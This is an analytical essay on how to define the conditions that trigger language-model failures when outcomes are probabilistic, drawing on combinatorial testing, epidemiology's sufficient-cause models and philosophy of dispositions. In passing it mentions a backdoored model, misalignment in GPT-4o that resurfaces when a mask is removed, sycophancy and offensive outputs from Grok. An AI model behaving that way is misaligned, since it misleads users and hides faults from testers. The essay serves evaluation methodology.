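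Developers can completely block some failures in the code around a model. A program can refuse to carry out a certain action, whatever the model outputs, and xAI stopped Grok's offensive replies on X by temporarily switching Grok off, which also stopped all its other replies. Most repairs to a model's behavior instead reduce one failure but increase another, as when Anthropic accepted wordier answers to recover coding quality. To judge such a tradeoff, a reader would need the rates of both failures before and after the change, and a list of the contexts the developer tested. Neither xAI's account of the Grok incident nor OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update includes such rates.

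## What a triggering interaction can still mean

In combinatorial testing, the definition of a triggering interaction applies only to systems that always fail or always pass in a given configuration. At least four definitions could replace it when conditions only raise or lower a failure rate. The table applies them to the backup program and the customer service model. The model invents a refund policy in 1% of conversations with neither of its two instructions, 4.8% with one and 20.2% with both.

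| A triggering interaction is | Backup program | Customer service model |
|---|---|---|
| a minimal set of conditions that takes the failure rate past a stated limit | compression and encryption, whatever the limit | no instructions, one or both, depending on the limit |
| a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects on a stated scale | compression and encryption interact | the instructions interact in percentage points but not in log-odds |
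| the set of conditions that an individual run needs in order to fail | every failing run needs both settings | some failing runs need both instructions, others one or none |
| the condition under which a tendency shows itself | the program tends to cut off files when both settings are on | the instructions bring out a tendency the model already had, or give it a new one |

A good replacement should give the FTFI number when every rate is 0% or 100%. Its result should depend as little as possible on the baseline and on choices such as a scale or a limit, and people should be able to act on that result.

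### A set of conditions that takes the rate past a limit

A tester can choose a limit for the failure rate and call a set of conditions a trigger if the rate exceeds that limit when all of them are present, but not when any one is removed. If every rate is 0% or 100%, any limit in between gives the ordinary FTFI number. The choice of scale doesn't matter, because a limit of 10% is the same as a limit of −2.2 in log-odds, so the same configurations exceed it.

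The triggering interaction depends on both the limit and the baseline. At a limit of 10%, the customer service model exceeds the limit only with both instructions. If its baseline were 16.7%, it would exceed the limit with no instructions, and the failure would have no trigger.

The definition also treats fairly similar rates as opposites when the limit lies between them. With the twenty small cues and a limit of 50%, for example, removing one of the twelve cues in a trigger lowers the rate by only about ten points. A tester can prevent this by requiring a gap, such as a rate above 20% with the whole set and below 5% when any one of its conditions is removed, although this adds a second arbitrary number. The two refund instructions narrowly meet this requirement. No set of cues does, because a single cue never moves the rate that far.

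In the yes-or-no formula, a trigger works whatever the other settings are, but the two refund instructions might produce far fewer failures in a prompt that also tells the model to quote only published policies. So the tester has to either state which prompts the trigger covers or make the absence of that third instruction part of the trigger, as the microwave's tester did with the child lock.

With those choices made, the definition suits anyone who has to approve or reject a prompt. The company can forbid every combination that exceeds its limit. It can also use the size of the smallest forbidden combinations to decide how large the combinations in a covering array need to be, though each test will need many runs.

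### A joint effect that the separate effects do not predict

If a triggering interaction is a departure from additivity, it doesn't match the FTFI number even for ordinary programs. A program with two independent faults departs from additivity although each fault needs only one condition, whereas a failure with a single one-condition trigger shows no departure. On the log-odds scale, a tester can't apply the definition to ordinary programs, because their failure rates of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds and the sums are undefined.

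This definition needs no limit, but its answer changes with the scale and, in percentage points, with the baseline. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. *Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions* gives the example of tobacco smoking and asbestos. Whether their joint effect on disease is larger than expected depends on how researchers measure an effect and on what joint effect they expect. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines a measure on the probability scale called the interaction contrast, which for two conditions A and B is

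IC = p_AB − p_A − p_B + p₀

For the refund example, it is 11.5 percentage points. According to the same article, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and others consider additive interactions more meaningful than multiplicative ones, although the regression models epidemiologists usually fit measure the multiplicative kind.

This definition helps developers predict failure rates. A developer with ten optional instructions has 1,024 possible prompts. If the instructions' effects add up on the log-odds scale, the developer can predict the failure rate of every prompt by measuring only the baseline and each instruction alone. If they don't, the developer has to test combinations too.

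A combination can depart from additivity without being bad, as GPT-4o-mini's results with three prompt constraints showed. The refund instructions are exactly additive in log-odds, yet together they produce failures in a fifth of conversations.

*Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions* also raises the question of whether a departure implies a mechanism that needs both factors. Answering it requires looking at individual cases, because a failure rate only gives an average across them.

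### What an individual run needs in order to fail

Suppose a tester could repeat a conversation with the same random numbers for picking tokens and change only the instructions. With those random numbers, each set of instructions would always pass or always fail, so the tester could look for the triggers of a failure as in an ordinary program.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let a single random number between 0 and 1 decide each run. The run fails when its number is below the failure rate for the instructions it received. In the refund example, this divides the runs into four groups:

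| Random number | Share of runs | Neither instruction | One instruction | Both instructions | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.010 | 1.0% | fails | fails | fails | 0 |
| 0.010 to 0.048 | 3.8% | passes | fails | fails | 1 |
| 0.048 to 0.202 | 15.4% | passes | passes | fails | 2 |
| above 0.202 | 79.8% | passes | passes | passes | never fails |

A run that needs two conditions behaves like the backup program. Each run has its own FTFI number, so the result is a distribution instead of a single number. If the rates were 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, every run would need both instructions, and the distribution would reduce to the ordinary FTFI number of 2.

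The number of conditions also depended on the limit because each limit picks out one point in the distribution. In the table, 4.8% of runs fail with at most one instruction and 20.2% with at most two, so the number at a limit of 10% is two. For the twenty cues, the number at a limit of 50% is twelve because the median run needs twelve to fail. About 61% of runs need between nine and fifteen cues, 1% need none, and 2.9% would pass with all twenty.

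This definition needs no limit. Rescaling the rates doesn't change the shares, but changing the baseline does. If the refund model's baseline were 50% and each instruction still multiplied the odds by 5, half the runs would need no instruction, 33.3% would need one, and 12.8% would need both.

The weak point is the rule that determines which random numbers produce a failure. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes", which is wrong, and "no", and the software assigns each a part of the range from 0 to 1, starting with the more probable answer. At a failure rate of 40%, "no" takes the numbers up to 0.6 and "yes" takes the rest. At 60%, "yes" takes the numbers up to 0.6 and "no" takes the rest. An instruction that raises the rate from 40% to 60% would reverse the outcome of every run, so the 60% that had succeeded would fail and the 40% that had failed would succeed. With long answers, the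 pairing between runs that share random numbers is looser still, because once two answers differ by a token, the same numbers apply to different choices.

Part of the result holds under any such rule. Once the tester fixes the random numbers, the earlier argument about problems with fixed outcomes also applies to the runs of a single request. At least 10.5% of runs must therefore fail with both instructions but not with either one alone.

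If the tester also knows that neither instruction ever prevents a failure, the minimum share of runs that need both instructions to fail rises to 11.5%. The 1% of runs that fail without instructions then also fail with A, with B and with both, so the runs that fail with A and the runs that fail with B overlap by at least 1% of all runs. At most 8.6% of runs therefore fail with at least one of the instructions alone, and at least 11.5% need both. This minimum equals the interaction contrast, so a departure from additivity in percentage points has a meaning for individual runs that a departure in log-odds lacks. The two refund instructions don't interact in log-odds, yet more than half of the failures that occur with both instructions would not occur with either one alone.

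A reviewer could use this result when examining a conversation that went wrong. Without instruction A, the failure rate falls from 20.2% to 4.8%, so at least 76% of the failures would not have happened if the company had left A out. The same is true of B. In at least 52% of failures, leaving out either instruction alone would have prevented the failure. These figures hold however the software uses its random numbers, but they describe failures as a group. Whether the failure in a particular conversation required both instructions can depend on details of the sampling software that most people never see.

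### Sufficient causes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists reached nearly the same definition while studying diseases. Rothman described each disease as the result of one or more sufficient causes, each a minimal set of conditions that together produce the disease. If any condition in a set is missing, that set does not produce the disease. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats his example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water is not sufficient to cause cholera, because other factors must also be present, but it is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient cause.

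*Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009) links this model to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote of insufficient but necessary parts of unnecessary but sufficient conditions. Turning on compression alone does not spoil a backup, but turning on both compression and encryption does. Compression is therefore an insufficient but necessary part of that pair. The pair is sufficient but unnecessary, because a full disk could also spoil a backup.

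The resemblance to software faults is exact when outcomes are fixed. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, point out that digital circuit designers call minimal sufficient causes "prime implicants". They also prove that several conditions must occur together in some sufficient cause if some individual would have the outcome with all of them present but not with any one of them missing. Epidemiologists call this joint occurrence a sufficient-cause interaction. Software testers apply the same criterion to a program when they ablate conditions one at a time.

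Nobody can observe the same patient with and without a risk factor over the same period, so VanderWeele and Richardson derive a test that uses only rates. For two conditions, the rate with both must exceed the sum of the rates with each alone. This comparison gave the 10.5% in the refund example. For three conditions, the rate with all three must exceed the sum of the three rates with one condition missing. In the invented figures for Grok's prompt, the failure rate was 9.1% with all eleven lines and 1.0% when any one of the three named lines was removed. The difference is 9.1 − 3 × 1.0 = 6.1 points, so about two thirds of the failures needed all three lines, even though the lines had purely additive effects on the log-odds.

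Real data often fail this test. VanderWeele and Richardson discuss a study of smoking and two genetic variants in 215 patients with bladder cancer and 191 people without it. Compared with people who had none of the three, the odds ratio for people with all three was 6.3. For people with two of the three, the odds ratios were 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4, which add up to 7.3. Because bladder cancer is rare, odds ratios are close to risk ratios, so the data fail the test. A sufficient cause that includes all three may still exist, because the test can confirm such a cause but can't rule one out. VanderWeele and Richardson also develop more powerful tests for when researchers know that a condition never prevents the outcome.

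Rates can only set limits on these interactions. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, notes that estimating them exactly is mathematically impossible, and calculates the range within which they must lie.

Knowing exactly when a system fails may not settle which conditions act together to cause the failure. One of VanderWeele and Richardson's examples can be restated as a program with three settings, X, Y and Z. The program fails when exactly one of Y and Z is on, and also when all three settings are on. The failure with all three on could be due to X and Y or to X and Z, because the program fails whenever either pair is on. A complete list of causes needs only one of these pairs. If a tester starts with all three on and turns off each one in turn, leaving the other two on, only turning off X stops the failure, yet the program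 never fails with only X on.

VanderWeele and Richardson assume that each individual's outcome is fixed for every combination of conditions. Fixing the random numbers makes this assumption true for a language model. VanderWeele and Robins drop the assumption in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (2012) and let chance affect the outcome even for one person under one set of conditions. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes their approach as giving each combination of conditions its own random term, which determines whether the combination is sufficient on a given occasion. A sufficient cause in the refund example would consist of A, B and a favorable draw of their random term.

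Including the random draw helps in counting how many past failures needed both instructions. Testers also have an advantage over epidemiologists, because someone who controls the software can often replay a conversation with the same random numbers, while an epidemiologist can't rerun a patient's life without smoking.

### The condition under which a tendency shows itself

Philosophers call the condition that brings out a disposition its stimulus, and the resulting behavior its manifestation. Many once thought that having a disposition just meant that the manifestation would occur under the stimulus, so that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. On that account, the backup program is disposed to cut off files when compression and encryption are both on, and the triggering interaction is the stimulus.

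David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), credits C. B. Martin with refuting this account. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would carry current if touched, but until then it has no disposition to do so. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead when a conductor touches it. A disposition that would disappear when tested is called finkish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) adds two other kinds of counterexample. Packing material can mask a glass's fragility by keeping the glass from breaking when struck, even though its structure is unchanged. A sturdy dish can mimic fragility if someone who hates the sound it makes would tear it apart whenever it was struck.

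Language models have close counterparts:

| Case | Glass, wire or dish | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The stimulus reveals a disposition | A blow breaks a fragile glass | An instruction to keep customers happy brings out a habit of promising too much |
| A mask hides a disposition | Packing protects the glass | OpenAI's instruction suppresses talk of goblins in a model that has the habit |
| A fink removes a disposition when tested | A circuit breaker cuts off a live wire | Software changes a model's activations whenever it detects a dangerous question |
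| Something else mimics a disposition | Someone tears up the sturdy dish | Faulty code garbles a sound model's answers |

Lewis tried to repair the old account by adding a causal basis, a property of the thing itself that, together with the stimulus, produces the manifestation. A finkish glass is fragile because it has a structure that would cause it to break if struck, provided it kept that structure long enough.

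The repaired account still leaves some choice about how many conditions a failure needs. The microwave fails at high power and 20 minutes unless its child lock is on. A tester can count three conditions, including the lock being off, or count two and say that the lock masks the failure. Lewis discusses the same choice for poisons, which kill unless the victim takes an antidote. He suggests that the two descriptions may differ only in their "styles of book-keeping", but prefers to include the absence of an antidote in the stimulus. Combinatorial testers also count the absence of a mask as a condition, so the FTFI number agrees with the dispositional definition only if that definition does the same.

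### Whether an instruction reveals, masks or changes a tendency

Whether an instruction can change a model's tendencies depends on what counts as the model. Lewis holds that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties, which it has regardless of its surroundings. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is a perfect duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, so it must be as fragile as they are. By this reasoning, two copies of a language model with different system prompts have the same dispositions because they have the same weights, so an instruction can reveal or mask a tendency but can't change it.

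Most people, however, use a deployed assistant, which consists of the weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software. If that whole is the object, editing the prompt changes the assistant's dispositions. Some philosophers take a similar view of the packed glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that it is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not that it is disposed to break when struck. Some dispositions also seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. Barbara Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, mentions a city whose vulnerability to attack depends partly on defenses outside its borders.

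For most practical purposes, which object to ask about depends on what other people will be able to alter. A company that publishes a model's weights should ask about the weights, because anyone can remove the prompt. A company that only offers a chatbot can reasonably ask about the whole assistant, including its prompt, if users can't override its instructions.

The claim that an instruction reveals a tendency can be empty. Grok 4 ranted in a tone that a journalist had requested. If that is enough to reveal a tendency, then a model that follows instructions has a tendency toward nearly everything it can be told to do. The claim is more informative when the instruction doesn't mention the failure, as when a model told to give definite answers invents refund policies. This is also true when several unrelated instructions have the same effect.

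A masked tendency looks the same as a cured one until someone tests without the mask. Mixing good data into harmful training data appeared to cure GPT-4o of its misalignment, but a request for a Python format brought it back. Because that training altered the weights, it may have changed the model's tendency as well as hiding part of it.

If an instruction changes the tendency of the deployed assistant, deleting the instruction should remove the whole effect. But this doesn't explain why the same instruction affects some models much more than others. Those differences must come from properties the models had before they received it.

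The right repair depends on the reading. A company that believes its instructions revealed a tendency should delete them and also look for the same failure in other prompts, because the tendency is still there. If it believes the instructions created the failure, deleting them is enough. If the failure only looks like a tendency, the company should fix the surrounding code.

Instructions that reveal a tendency can also make rare failures easier to measure. Suppose one model invents refund policies in 1% of conversations and another in 0.01%. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the second model fail at least once. If the two instructions multiply its odds of failing by 25, as they do for the first model, its rate rises to 0.25%, and about 1,200 conversations are enough. This method assumes that the instructions multiply both models' odds by the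 same factor, which the tester would have to check separately.

### How strongly a thing is disposed

If "fragile" means only that a glass would break if struck, one glass can't be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), list this among several problems with accounts of this kind. They propose instead that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where the stimulus occurs. For a fragile glass, these cases would include falls from different heights onto different surfaces.

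They use the example of a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. It breaks if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force, but it survives nearly every fall, so it is not fragile. A language model with a planted backdoor is similar. The triggering interaction is sharp because the model produces gibberish almost every time the chosen phrase appears, but its general disposition to produce gibberish is very weak.

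Vetter goes further and leaves out the stimulus altogether. She defines a disposition by its manifestation alone, so a fragile thing is one that can easily break. Some dispositions require only that the thing can respond at all. One break proves that a steel bridge is breakable, but not that it is fragile. Likewise, one bad answer proves that a model can give such answers, but not that it is prone to them. Her view fits a model that invents policies in 1% of conversations with no special instruction, because there may be no stimulus to find. On this view, the backup program's failure also has no FTFI number. The program is disposed to cut off files to some degree, and that degree is two in eight if its eight configurations count equally.

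Counting the cases is a serious problem because there are infinitely many possible falls and prompts. Vetter suggests taking a finite set of cases, as varied as possible, and counting those in which the manifestation occurs. She compares Ann, who gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her and at no other time, with Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, or ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if they are angry equally often, Betty is more irascible because her anger is harder to avoid.

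A covering array is a finite but highly varied set of conditions, so a tester who runs one and reports the average failure rate is measuring a disposition in roughly this sense. Calculating the average doesn't require a cutoff or a choice between percentages and log-odds. However, the average depends on which conditions are in the array, and calling the model "prone" to the failure does require a cutoff.

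Randomness creates a further difficulty. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking each time it falls. If a type of fall counts only when the object would certainly break, no type counts, and the object isn't fragile. Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the falls in which it would probably break. Vetter replies that this describes a disposition to have a high chance of breaking, and that the proposal needs two thresholds, one for the chance and one for the share of falls. She would treat every possible outcome of every fall as a separate case. For a language model, this amounts to counting individual runs, each with its own context and random numbers.

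Her count is simpler, but a tester has a reason to keep the context separate from the chance of failure. Suppose one model fails in 1% of runs in each of 100 contexts, while another always fails in one of the 100 and never in the others. Both fail in 1% of cases overall. If a tester runs each context once, the second model will fail exactly once, and the first has a 37% chance of also failing exactly once. Ten more runs in the context where the failure occurred would almost certainly tell the models apart. The second model would fail all ten, so its developers could look for the trigger in that context. The first would probably pass all ten, and no single context would be worth avoiding.
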